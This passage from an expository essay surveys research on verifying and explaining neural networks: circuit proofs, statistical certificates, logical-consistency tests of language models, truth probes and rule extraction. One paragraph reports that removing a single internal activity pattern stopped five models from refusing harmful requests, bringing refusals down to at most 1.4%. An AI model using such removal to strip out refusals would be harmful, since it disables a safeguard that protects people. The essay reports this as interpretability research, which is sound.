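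This is a good answer for those two examples, but much of what a language model learns lies somewhere between them. ARC has not tested the answer either, because its researchers want to explain purely computational cases first. Anyone explaining why a chatbot's statements are consistent could not postpone the problem, because many of those statements come from text written by people, who contradict one another.

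### Confidence in an explanation that could be overturned

A consistency proof would show that a network never contradicts itself, while a heuristic explanation would estimate how often it does, perhaps once in ten million conversations. Such an estimate could be enough for many purposes, because a contradiction does not commit a network to every other statement, as it does in a classical formal system.

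The estimate may be far too low. In the catastrophe example, suppose that the three conditions share a hidden cause, so that in one of every million cases where the first condition holds, the other two hold as well. The true probability would then be about 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate. People can discover such a mistake by sampling when events are common, but not for the rarest events, where ARC most wants to replace sampling.

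djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, says of mathematics that "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". Unproved expectations are less durable. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May to a conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. Eighty years had not been long enough for mathematicians to find the structure that refuted it.

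ARC hopes to earn confidence by searching for structure so thoroughly that it probably misses little of importance. It can also prove theorems about its methods. Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of layers and a wide enough network, their method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The theorem covers networks with polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU. This gives good reason to trust the method on random networks, but the error in the theorem is an average over all settings of the parameters, so a particular network may be an exception. Training selects networks for what they do, and might select one of the exceptions.

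A theorem about average error across training runs would partly address this worry, and ARC's conjecture includes a version for trained networks. But ARC does not require the program that uses an explanation to be able to verify it. For example, an explanation might include the claim that training happened to produce an unusual network, which nobody could confirm from the parameters alone without a lot of computation. Rival companies that distrust each other could each check a proof, but to rely on one of ARC's explanations they would have to trust whoever produced it during training.

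## The view that proofs should check explanations found by other means

If a proof could check an explanation of a network, it wouldn't matter who had produced the explanation or how. Some researchers therefore want people or automated tools to study the network and propose a mechanism, which a proof would then show to be correct over a stated range of inputs. People would understand the network through the proposed mechanism, and the proof would give them confidence in it.

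Wu and colleagues used proofs in this way to compare explanations of the networks that combine shuffles. Their theorems are about a network's accuracy. Other researchers check the explanation more directly by proving that a circuit (a subset of the network's components) gives nearly the same output as the whole network.

### What a theorem about a circuit states

The small network f(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), which outputs the larger of its two inputs, shows what such a theorem involves. Suppose someone proposes that the network only copies a. The circuit is then the direct path from a to the output, and we run it alone by setting the ReLU unit's output to 0. The circuit agrees exactly with the network whenever b is at most a. If b may exceed a by up to 0.1, the two agree to within 0.1. If a and b can be anything between 0 and 1, the circuit and the network can differ by as much as 1.

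So the theorem has to specify a range of inputs, a tolerance, and what happens to the components outside the circuit. It then states that, for every input z in the range,

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ tolerance

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a copy of the circuit to the network and give both the same input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. In the small example, this difference is ReLU(b − a).

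Their search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping each removal if the circuit's score for the correct label stays within the tolerance. They compared a version that tests this condition on three images with one that uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove it for every image in a small region around each of the three. They then checked how many of the circuits from the testing version met the condition across the same regions.

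| Network | Components | Average circuit size, tested / proved | Tested circuits that held across the regions | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

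The proved circuits all hold, since the search keeps only removals that the verifier has proved safe. They are only slightly larger than the tested circuits, though testing takes less than a second. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, which used only three images and would probably have done better with a few hundred nearby ones.

Setting the other components to 0 is also somewhat arbitrary, since a component may never take that value in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove a second kind of theorem, in which the components outside the circuit may take any values they would have on some input in a given region. Depending on the network, 33% to 63% of the circuits found by testing with the other components set to 0 or to their averages met this condition.

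These theorems give a good deal of confidence that a circuit describes the network, but only near three images. Another three images may need a different circuit. The search produces a list of, say, 19 filters out of 72. The other 53 can be switched off near those images, but the list doesn't explain what the 19 detect, so someone would still have to study them to understand the network's answer.

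### Several correct circuits for one network

Researchers generally prefer small circuits because they are easier to interpret, although finding the smallest can take far too long. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show that "smallest" can mean several things. The network has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- A copies y.
- B and C each copy x.
- D and E each output 1 if x and y differ, and 0 otherwise.
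- F always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1. B and C cancel each other, and so do D and E, which leaves y.

The circuit {A} gives the right output on all four possible inputs, and no correct circuit is smaller. The circuit {B, D} is also always right, because x and whether x and y differ together determine y, and removing any part of it breaks it. The circuit {A, B, C} is right too. Removing any one component breaks it, but removing B and C together does not.

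A verifier would certify all three, though {A} reads y directly and {B, D} reconstructs it from a comparison. Neither reliably predicts what a change to the network would do. Someone who took {A} as the explanation would expect B not to matter, but switching off B alone in the full network makes the output wrong whenever x is 1. Someone who relied on {B, D} would expect A not to matter, but switching off A makes the network output 0 every time. The theorems don't reveal this because they cover only the case where all the components outside the circuit are switched off at once, which leaves the cancellations intact.

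A stricter theorem would require the circuit to work even if each outside component independently took any value it can have. None of the three circuits would pass. A correct circuit would need all of A to E, so it would predict the effects of changes better but hardly simplify the network. Hadad and colleagues show that under strict conditions of this kind, adding components to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. A search that removes components one at a time therefore ends at a circuit from which nothing more can be dropped, though a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network.

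Trained networks have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when its two inputs differ. The network was small enough that they could examine every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid readings as a sequence of logical operations. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm required, and both passed perfectly.

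Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One option is to require only that it help people predict or control the network. This seems right if understanding is a set of abilities, since two people can understand the same thing in different ways. But when two explanations lead to different predictions about the same change, at least one of them is wrong, and a proof that both match the network's outputs doesn't show which one.

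*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that the search will return the same circuit after a limited number of edits to the dataset it uses. This eases the worry that a circuit depends on a few odd examples, but a search with this guarantee could still return {B, D} every time.

### A circuit built to be verified

The circuits in Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) come closer to language. One task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and another is to choose a square or curly closing bracket. Both require finding the opening mark and copying its type. Somani used a language model about the size of GPT-2, trained with simpler components than usual and with its normalisation layers removed, so that a solver could analyse it. A solver is a program that searches for a case in which a formula holds, or proves there is none.

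Somani first looked for circuits in this trained model and tested each on prompts not used to choose it. An early bracket circuit got 9 of 256 prompts wrong, and a later one got 1 wrong. The next circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier words. A quotation circuit with 17 connections got 1 of 512 prompts wrong. Since the two tasks are similar, the difference in size probably reflects how training happened to spread the two behaviours through the model.

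Somani then replaced two attention heads in the quotation circuit with short programs, to make a circuit that could be verified. The programs use simple rules about symbols and positions to choose which earlier words to read. After retraining, the model answered all 1,280 prompts in the chosen set correctly. But deleting both programs changed none of its answers, so the model did not depend on them.

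The explanation was a backup route that the model already had. Before any programs were installed, deleting the two original heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right, and retraining had extended this route to the other 24. After retraining, a much smaller model, with about 8,000 parameters, also bypassed the installed program while still behaving correctly. Somani therefore froze everything except the parameters that carry the programs' results into the rest of the model, so training could not create a new route around the programs.

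The final circuit has three connections. Information passes from the words to the model's first layer of ordinary units, then to one program, then to the answer. In about 67 seconds, Somani's verifier established that:

- the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts;
- changes to irrelevant content don't affect its choice;
- each connection is needed for 640 of the prompts;
- the choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state shifts by up to 0.01.

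Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to show that its answers are right. Running it could not establish the guarantee about small shifts, which covers infinitely many cases. No guarantee extends to prompts outside the set, and the solver found a short artificial one on which the circuit fails.

People can understand this circuit well because its central step is a readable program that Somani put there. Somani sums up the lesson as "We must build the object we can verify," and nothing in the result shows that the original attention heads followed the same rule. Even for the rebuilt model, the circuit is a poor guide to what a change would do. Someone who knew only the circuit would expect deleting its program to make half the answers wrong, but in the full model, deleting both programs leaves 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right because the backup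 route is still there.

Biologists have met similar difficulties. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted singing immediately, but singing recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The effect of removing a part depends on how the rest of the system responds.

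A failed proof can be more instructive than a successful one. In a separate experiment, Somani tested a proposed program for a quotation circuit from other researchers' work. The program matched the circuit on every example used to select it, but the solver then found a three-symbol input for which the circuit outputs a single quotation mark and the program outputs a double one. This counterexample gives anyone who believed the program a specific case to study and a reason to look for the rule the circuit does follow.

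### Checking every step of an explanation

A circuit may give the right output for reasons other than the proposed ones, so it makes sense to check the intermediate steps as well. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for this, called axioms. These are standards for judging an explanation, not premises from which a network might reason.

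Palumbo and colleagues treat an explanation as a readable program whose steps correspond to stages of the network. They also require a way to translate the network's internal numbers into the program's terms and back. The conditions are that, on nearly all inputs:

1. The program, run from the beginning, reaches the same state as the network after each step.
2. Each step of the program, given the network's actual state before that step, produces the right next state.
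3. The network's answer stays the same if the program does all the work up to some point and the network finishes it.
4. The answer also stays the same if the program replaces only one step.

Checking each step separately isn't enough, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on half of them.

The main test was a small transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten conditions such as "p or not q", which use up to five variables, and the network must determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all ten. It is right 99.76% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues found that its first layer groups the symbols into conditions and its second tests possible choices by brute force. There are 32 ways to make five variables true or false, and 34 units in the second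 layer respond to different groups of them. If any of these units is strongly active, the network outputs "yes".

The account of the first layer matched the network on every test input, apart from the order of the two parts of a condition. Palumbo and colleagues compared two readings of the 34 units. In the simpler one, a unit becomes active if any of a certain set of choices satisfies the conditions. The other allows more complicated rules, in which a satisfying choice can also make a unit less active.

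| Reading of the 34 units | Wrong about which units are active | Changes the network's answer when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% of inputs | 0.3% |
| Complicated | 18.2% of inputs | 1.3% |

These figures are upper limits at 95% confidence. A researcher who looked only at the answers would prefer the simple reading, but it describes what happens inside the network less accurately. Neither reading is very accurate, although the test is demanding because an error about any one of the 34 units counts. The substitution also worked well only when the researchers set the active units' activation above the cut-off they used for reading them. Without this adjustment, substituting the simple reading changed up to 13.5% of answers.

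Here the understanding came from the researchers, who noticed which symbols the first layer combines and guessed that the second tries out choices. They used the conditions to guide that work and to find where the account was weak. But the conditions can't determine how exact an account should be. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation of a network that does clock arithmetic with 113 hours. The explanation matched perfectly when two internal states counted as the same if they led to the same answer, but it failed on almost every input when the numbers at one stage had to agree to one decimal place.

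### Certificates from experiments

Palumbo and colleagues relied on test inputs because a proof covering every input would have been much harder. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use experiments, and they prove theorems about what those experiments can establish. Their certificate is a rule for when to stop experimenting and accept a claim about a mechanism. They prove that the probability of the rule accepting a false claim is no higher than a chosen limit, such as 5%.

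One example compares two small networks whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input when read after a certain delay. In one network, the units feed back into each other, while the other is a simple chain. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials.

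Ordinary training produces less extreme cases. He and colleagues studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random starting point. Given the prompt "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Ann". If Ann gives the drink instead, the answer is "Bob". To find the heads that carry the answer, the researchers copied some heads' outputs from one version of a prompt into the other. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this switched the model's answer to the other name on more than 90% of prompts.

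All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was enough in two models, four models needed two heads, and three models needed three heads. In the remaining model, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

The cost of a certificate depends on how close the claim is to being false. If α is the permitted chance of error, the average number of trials is at least

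ln(1/α) / D

where D measures how much evidence one trial provides, on average, against the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. Suppose the claim is that copying a set of heads works on more than 90% of prompts, and α is 5%. If it really works on 95%, a certificate needs at least 180 trials or so. If it works on 91%, it needs at least 5,200. Near the threshold, quick estimates are unreliable. When researchers simply read the result off 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

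These methods work on much larger models than proofs can handle. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220. They had predicted how much computation each certificate would take, and about nine in ten fell within the predicted range. Showing that some set of heads is sufficient took much less computation than showing that no smaller set is, because the second claim requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials.

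A certified set of heads may still fail on nearly one prompt in ten, and the certificate covers only the kind of prompts the researchers generated. It also identifies which heads the answer passes through, but not what they do to it. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, and He and colleagues' circuit claims mostly show that a component matters.

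Another of their results is more useful because it lets people predict what a particular change to a model would do. Five of the models refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests. He and colleagues certified that removing one pattern of internal activity from each model would stop it refusing more than 90% of such requests. After the removal, the models refused at most 1.4%. Adding such a pattern made them refuse nearly all harmless requests. Being able to predict these effects is part of understanding refusal, but it doesn't explain how the models recognise a harmful request.

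### What makes a mechanistic explanation good

Most of the theorems and certificates concern whether an explanation fits the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of fit. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if each of its steps matches what the network does at that stage. Hadad and colleagues prove behavioural faithfulness near a few images, while Palumbo and colleagues give conditions that test for explanatory faithfulness.

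Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that theorems are the main aim of this research. In their view, researchers mainly want to know why a network generalises as it does. To count as mechanistic, in their account, an explanation must make testable predictions, and it must also:

- concern the network itself, and not the software around it;
- refer to things that really exist inside the network;
- give an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.

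Many explanations can meet these requirements. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers should prefer ones that are simple, that still work on new cases, and that are hard to vary, meaning that small edits would make them fit worse or add needless complexity. They also value explanations that account for many behaviours with the same parts. Circuits do poorly at this because researchers usually find a separate one for each task. Hadad and colleagues' method is narrower still, with a separate circuit for every three images.

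Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard such virtues as signs that an explanation is true. That seems reasonable in general, but simplicity can mislead when a network has redundant parts. The circuit {A} in the toy network and Somani's three-connection circuit are both simple but poor guides to the effects of changes. A proof that a circuit matches the network's outputs doesn't solve this problem, so researchers also need to test changes that the theorem doesn't cover.

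A good explanation could also yield a proof of consistency. A network that estimates how many customers are over a given age is consistent if it adds up a non-negative amount for each year above that age. Suppose only a circuit in the network does this, and a verifier proves that the circuit's estimate is always within 5 of the network's. The network's estimate could then be 5 below the circuit's for "over 30" and 5 above it for "over 40", so the network could still estimate more customers over 40 than over 30 unless the circuit's two estimates are at least 10 apart.

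## What could serve as a network's axioms

Once someone has written down the condition that a network must never estimate more customers over 40 than over 30, a verifier can prove that the network meets it. To prove that a network's reasoning as a whole is consistent, we would need a set of sentences to serve as its axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. One objection is that a trained network has neither, so the idea of consistency doesn't apply to it. For axioms, researchers could try the network's parameters, the statements it affirms, beliefs they find in its internal state, or explicit rules they extract from it or build into it.

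### The parameters

The parameters are exact and complete, which makes them a natural place to start. The small network f(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) amounts to two definitions in the language of arithmetic:

- h is b − a if b is greater than a, and 0 otherwise.
- The output is a + h.

A language model needs billions of such lines, but each one defines a new quantity in terms of earlier ones. These definitions are consistent as long as arithmetic is, because replacing each new name with the expression that defines it would turn any contradiction into one that used only arithmetic. The same is true of every network, including one with random parameters.

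Suppose a network answers "yes" both to "Does August come before September?" and to "Does September come before August?". Its definitions imply that it outputs "yes" to each question, and these two statements about its outputs are true and compatible. The answers conflict as claims about months, but the definitions don't mention months. We would therefore learn nothing about how the network reasons from a proof that its definitions are consistent. A verifier does need the definitions as premises to prove theorems, but that makes them axioms about the network, and the objection was that the network has no axioms of its own.

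### The statements a model affirms

Language models produce sentences, so we could collect a set of those to serve as axioms. We would fix a model, its instructions and its settings, then ask it a long list of yes-or-no questions, each in a new conversation. If the model answers "yes" to "Is it true that p?", we would add p to the set. If it answers "no", we would add "not p", and if it answers "cannot be determined", we would add nothing.

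Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, give an example of how such a set could be inconsistent. A model answers "yes" to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and "no" to "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?". The two negations cancel, so the questions are equivalent and the answers contradict each other. In classical logic, everything else then follows:

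1. Cats are mammals, by the answer to the plain question.
2. Cats are not mammals, by the answer to the question with two negations.
3. Cats are mammals or pigs can fly. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is.
4. Pigs can fly. This follows from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the other possibility.

Suppose the axioms are the statements a network affirms, and the rules are those of classical logic. If the network misreads one double negative and so affirms both a statement and its negation, every sentence follows from the axioms, including "pigs can fly", and the theory is worthless.

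To measure how often models make mistakes, Gu and Chen built 350 families of questions, each with an original and four reworded versions. In one original, the premises are that the ground is wet whenever it rains and that it is raining now, and the question is whether the ground is wet. One version replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which is logically equivalent. Other versions add two negations, replace the question with its opposite, or change only the phrasing. In April 2026, Gu and Chen put all 1,750 questions to five models, testing two of the models at two levels of reasoning effort.

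| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

In the families that included a contrapositive, GPT-5.4-mini answered both it and the original correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 98.7% when only the phrasing changed. This suggests that the logic caused more trouble than the wording. Still, a model that answers "no" to a question with two negations may have interpreted the question differently, as people sometimes do. Gu and Chen checked the questions by hand but did not test whether other people found them natural. Someone has to decide that two English questions express the same claim before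 calling the answers contradictory.

The right-hand column also measures something stricter than consistency. A model that treated cats as reptiles and answered all five versions accordingly would be consistent but would fail the family. A model that declined to answer would also fail. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20% of families. It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions and got the other 131 right. By the definition above, it affirmed nothing false, so its statements contained no contradiction. The table's percentages are therefore lower limits on the share of families free of contradiction.

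Even a perfect score would not prove that a model is consistent. If a model passed all 350 families, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.9%, and that bound would apply only to questions like those in the test. The test also scores each family separately, so it can miss a contradiction between statements from several families, like the three claims about the heights of Ann, Bea and Cleo. A consistency theorem would cover every question in the specification and every combination of answers, so a single contradiction would make it false. For a model with such a contradiction, the prover would have to choose a narrower set of questions, or one of the weaker logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

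### Consistency that anyone can add

Models can also state how likely they think a claim is. To be consistent, the probabilities they give a claim and its opposite should add up to 1. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in 2,304 situations from a simulation in which agents run by the model exchange opinions. They turned each claim into its opposite and changed every probability p in the question to 1 − p, so that the information stayed the same. The model's two answers added up to 1.18 on average. Anyone who treated these probabilities as fair prices would pay an average of $1.18 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $1.

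Qwen and two other small models all failed a cleaner test, which used pairs such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue" where one had to be true. The discrepancy was two to ten times the change from an ordinary paraphrase, depending on the model and conditions.

There is a simple way to remove it. If q is the model's stated probability, replace it with

r(claim) = [q(claim) + 1 − q(opposite)] / 2

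Suppose the model gives 0.70 for red and 0.48 for blue. The new values are 0.61 and 0.39, which add up to 1. The sum is always 1 because the q terms cancel when we add r(claim) and r(opposite), leaving 2/2.

This is a complete, one-line consistency proof that covers every claim and every network. It gives no understanding of the network because it works whatever the network does. It doesn't make the answers true either. When Imel and Qi ran the simulation with the corrected numbers, the final answers were more accurate than the better wording's answers for only one of the three models. They also point out that a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent.

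So the source of the consistency matters. If the model's own way of weighing evidence kept the two numbers consistent, a proof would have to describe part of that process, and a reader could learn from it. But if a correction added afterwards made them consistent, the same theorem could be proved without describing how the model weighs evidence.

### Beliefs in the internal state

Someone confused by a double negative may give contradictory answers about whether cats are mammals, but their beliefs about cats are usually consistent. A model's inconsistent answers may likewise be poor expressions of consistent beliefs. Researchers look for such beliefs by training a probe to classify statements as true or false using only the model's internal state just after it processes each statement.

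A probe that does this well may still have found something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each of which a pattern of internal activity can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* The pattern should mark statements correctly on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth.
- *Coherence.* It should respect logic, so that a statement and its negation get opposite marks and a rephrased statement keeps its mark.
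- *Uniformity.* The same pattern should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the pattern when it chooses its output, so that altering the pattern makes its answers worse.

None of these is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added sentences with "not", such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is weak evidence too, because the marks would be just as coherent if they tracked what is true in some imagined world.

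The coherence requirement is a problem for anyone trying to prove that a model's beliefs are consistent. If a probe's readings contradict one another, researchers can conclude that the probe has not found the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein report that probes' failures with negation have already prompted others to look for patterns that respect it. Herrmann and Levinstein connect the requirement to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs largely fit together. If researchers accept only coherent patterns as beliefs, a theorem that the beliefs are consistent partly reflects how the researchers chose the patterns.

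The same network can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which layer a researcher reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is always backwards. On statements like those in training, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. A researcher who used one of these probes would conclude that Llama rejects both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". The problem disappears in the middle layers.

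Other failures remained in the later layers. Probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, but one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was there in a different form. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" also changed the pattern, and for simple facts the pattern with the question was almost unrelated to the one without it.

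Some of the evidence is positive. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes trained on plain text to statements in a chat format, where they still scored 0.92 on one model and 0.99 on another. But it cautions that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models contain some patterns that mark truth across many subjects and others that work only for particular kinds of truth, such as ethical or fictional truth. Altering the specialised patterns changed the models' behaviour more effectively. A single list of beliefs would have to come from the general patterns, which seem to influence behaviour less.

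Negation is a particular weakness, which matters here because a contradiction consists of a statement and its negation. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) found that small transformers learned general representations of variables and of connectives such as "and", but no unified representation of "not". *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements to its own probes, which seemed to satisfy accuracy and use but only partly satisfied coherence. The tests are also lenient by the standards of a proof. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counted a probe as carrying over to statements with "and" and "or" if it scored above 0.5, the level expected by chance.

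### Beliefs that predict behaviour

The best evidence that language models have something like beliefs comes from their behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 in each of three fields. In the medical cases, one question asked how likely it was that a patient had kidney disease. Three others asked whether to act if action required a probability of at least a third, if missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or if acting was a bet at two to one. Someone who simply weighs expected gains and losses would make the same decision in all three.

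Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and then predicted the remaining answers from that number. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were harder to predict and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

An observer who knows the number can predict decisions the model has not yet made, which is part of what understanding requires. A consistency theorem would not supply the number. But Smolin and Wilder infer a separate number for each case, so they test whether a model's answers about one patient fit together, not whether its beliefs about different matters do.

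They also found that these beliefs depend on what the model has just written as well as on its parameters. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case and give a probability after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece the model had written. A theorem about the network's beliefs would therefore have to specify the conversation, and the point in it, at which the network holds them.

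Another difficulty is that beliefs need not resemble sentences. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers allows for representations that work more like maps, and Llama's circle of months may be an example. The content of such a representation can be described as the set of possible worlds in which it is accurate. Any such set with at least one world in it is consistent, because everything it implies is true in that world. Once a researcher has described a representation this way, a consistency proof would add little. Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually build "thought loggers", systems that record a model's relevant beliefs and goals over time. Such a log would supply the missing list of sentences, but the logger would first have to translate the model's internal state into sentences.

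### Rules extracted from a network

For small networks, researchers can sometimes recover rules instead of beliefs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate trained transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. If they can replace the network's normalisation steps with simpler ones, there is a program that matches the network exactly, but it is usually far too long to read. They then remove every part that makes little difference to the network's answers.

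One of their networks finds the most frequent letter in a string. Its full translation had 16,201,616 lines, and the shortened program has three. The program calculates each letter's share of the string, turns the shares into scores, and picks the letter with the highest score.

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the method worked for the networks that could handle the longer strings. On tasks about formal languages, where the network has to learn which strings obey a set of rules, it worked for 9 of the 14 networks that could handle them. It failed for every network that couldn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that those networks solve the tasks in more tangled ways that no short program describes.

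Another of their networks learned to continue strings of brackets nested at most four deep. The extracted program follows three rules:

- An opening bracket may come next if fewer than four brackets are open.
- A closing bracket may come next if at least one is open.
- The string may end if none is open.

One consistency property that concerns the network's task is that the rules never forbid every continuation. They allow an opening bracket when fewer than four brackets are open, and a closing bracket when four are open. This proof explains why the property holds, and it works for any depth limit of one or more. But a reader who has the three rules can already predict every permitted continuation, so most of the understanding came from extracting the rules.

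The proof also applies to the program and may not apply to the network. Huang and colleagues accept a program if its answers match the network's on at least 90% of test strings, so the network might still forbid every continuation of some string where the two differ.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) can prove much more about programs of this kind, using C-RASP, a related language based on counting. Their program for balanced brackets of any depth keeps a running count of opening and closing brackets. It accepts a string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the final totals are equal. To check a property, they translate the program into a language that engineers use for control systems and run an existing verifier on it. The verifier can prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings, however long,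 or find a string on which they differ. In one set of tests, they searched for simpler versions of 18 programs and, within their time limit, found versions that they proved equivalent for 15.

These are proofs about readable rules, and they cover infinitely many inputs. However, Jiang and colleagues found the rules with software that makes random changes to a program and keeps mostly the ones that classify example strings better. They did not extract the rules from a trained network, and a transformer trained on the same strings might follow different ones. To apply the theorem to the transformer, someone would have to prove that the transformer and the program agree on every input.

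### Rules built into a network

That step is easier if the rules come first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes software that compiles RASP programs into transformer parameters, and a further step that can make those parameters resemble the results of ordinary training. If the compiler is correct, a theorem about the program is also a theorem about the network. Such a network does have axioms, in the sense that people wrote its rules before it existed, and they understood those rules before anyone proved anything about them.

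Logicians have tried to find out which rules a transformer could follow in principle. In *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, Lin and Barcelo (2025) describe an exact match for one idealised kind. In these transformers, each attention step looks at a single earlier position, the one with the highest score, and the network has no other information about position. For each such network that accepts or rejects strings, there is a sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some") that is true of exactly the strings it accepts. A network that accepts a string only if every a has a b somewhere after it corresponds to:

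∀x (a(x) → ∃y (y > x ∧ b(y)))

Translating the whole network produces a single axiom, which can be far larger than the network. The axiom describes strings, and it is consistent if at least one string fits it, which means that the network accepts at least one input. A network that checked claims and accepted only false ones would therefore still have a consistent axiom.

Real transformers also blend information from many positions, which makes them harder to describe. The idealised transformers can't, for example, tell whether a string contains more a's than b's, while C-RASP programs can. Lin and Barcelo consider a different idealisation, which gives equal attention to every position and better approximates transformers in use.

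### Choosing the axioms

Explicit rules can be consistent and still be wrong. Jiang and colleagues' software produced a program for recognizing balanced brackets from examples alone, and the program classified 99.5% of the test strings correctly. It either accepts or rejects every string, never both, but some of its answers are wrong, so it doesn't define balanced brackets. Someone has to compare it with a correct definition to discover this, because a consistency proof doesn't show that the rules are true.

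A network may also have more than one correct set of rules. In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) discusses two versions of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The first repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. The second divides the larger by the smaller and keeps the remainder, so 48 and 18 give 12, then 18 and 12 give 6, which divides 12 exactly and is the answer. A program that subtracts follows both descriptions, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. A program that finds remainders in some other way follows only the second.

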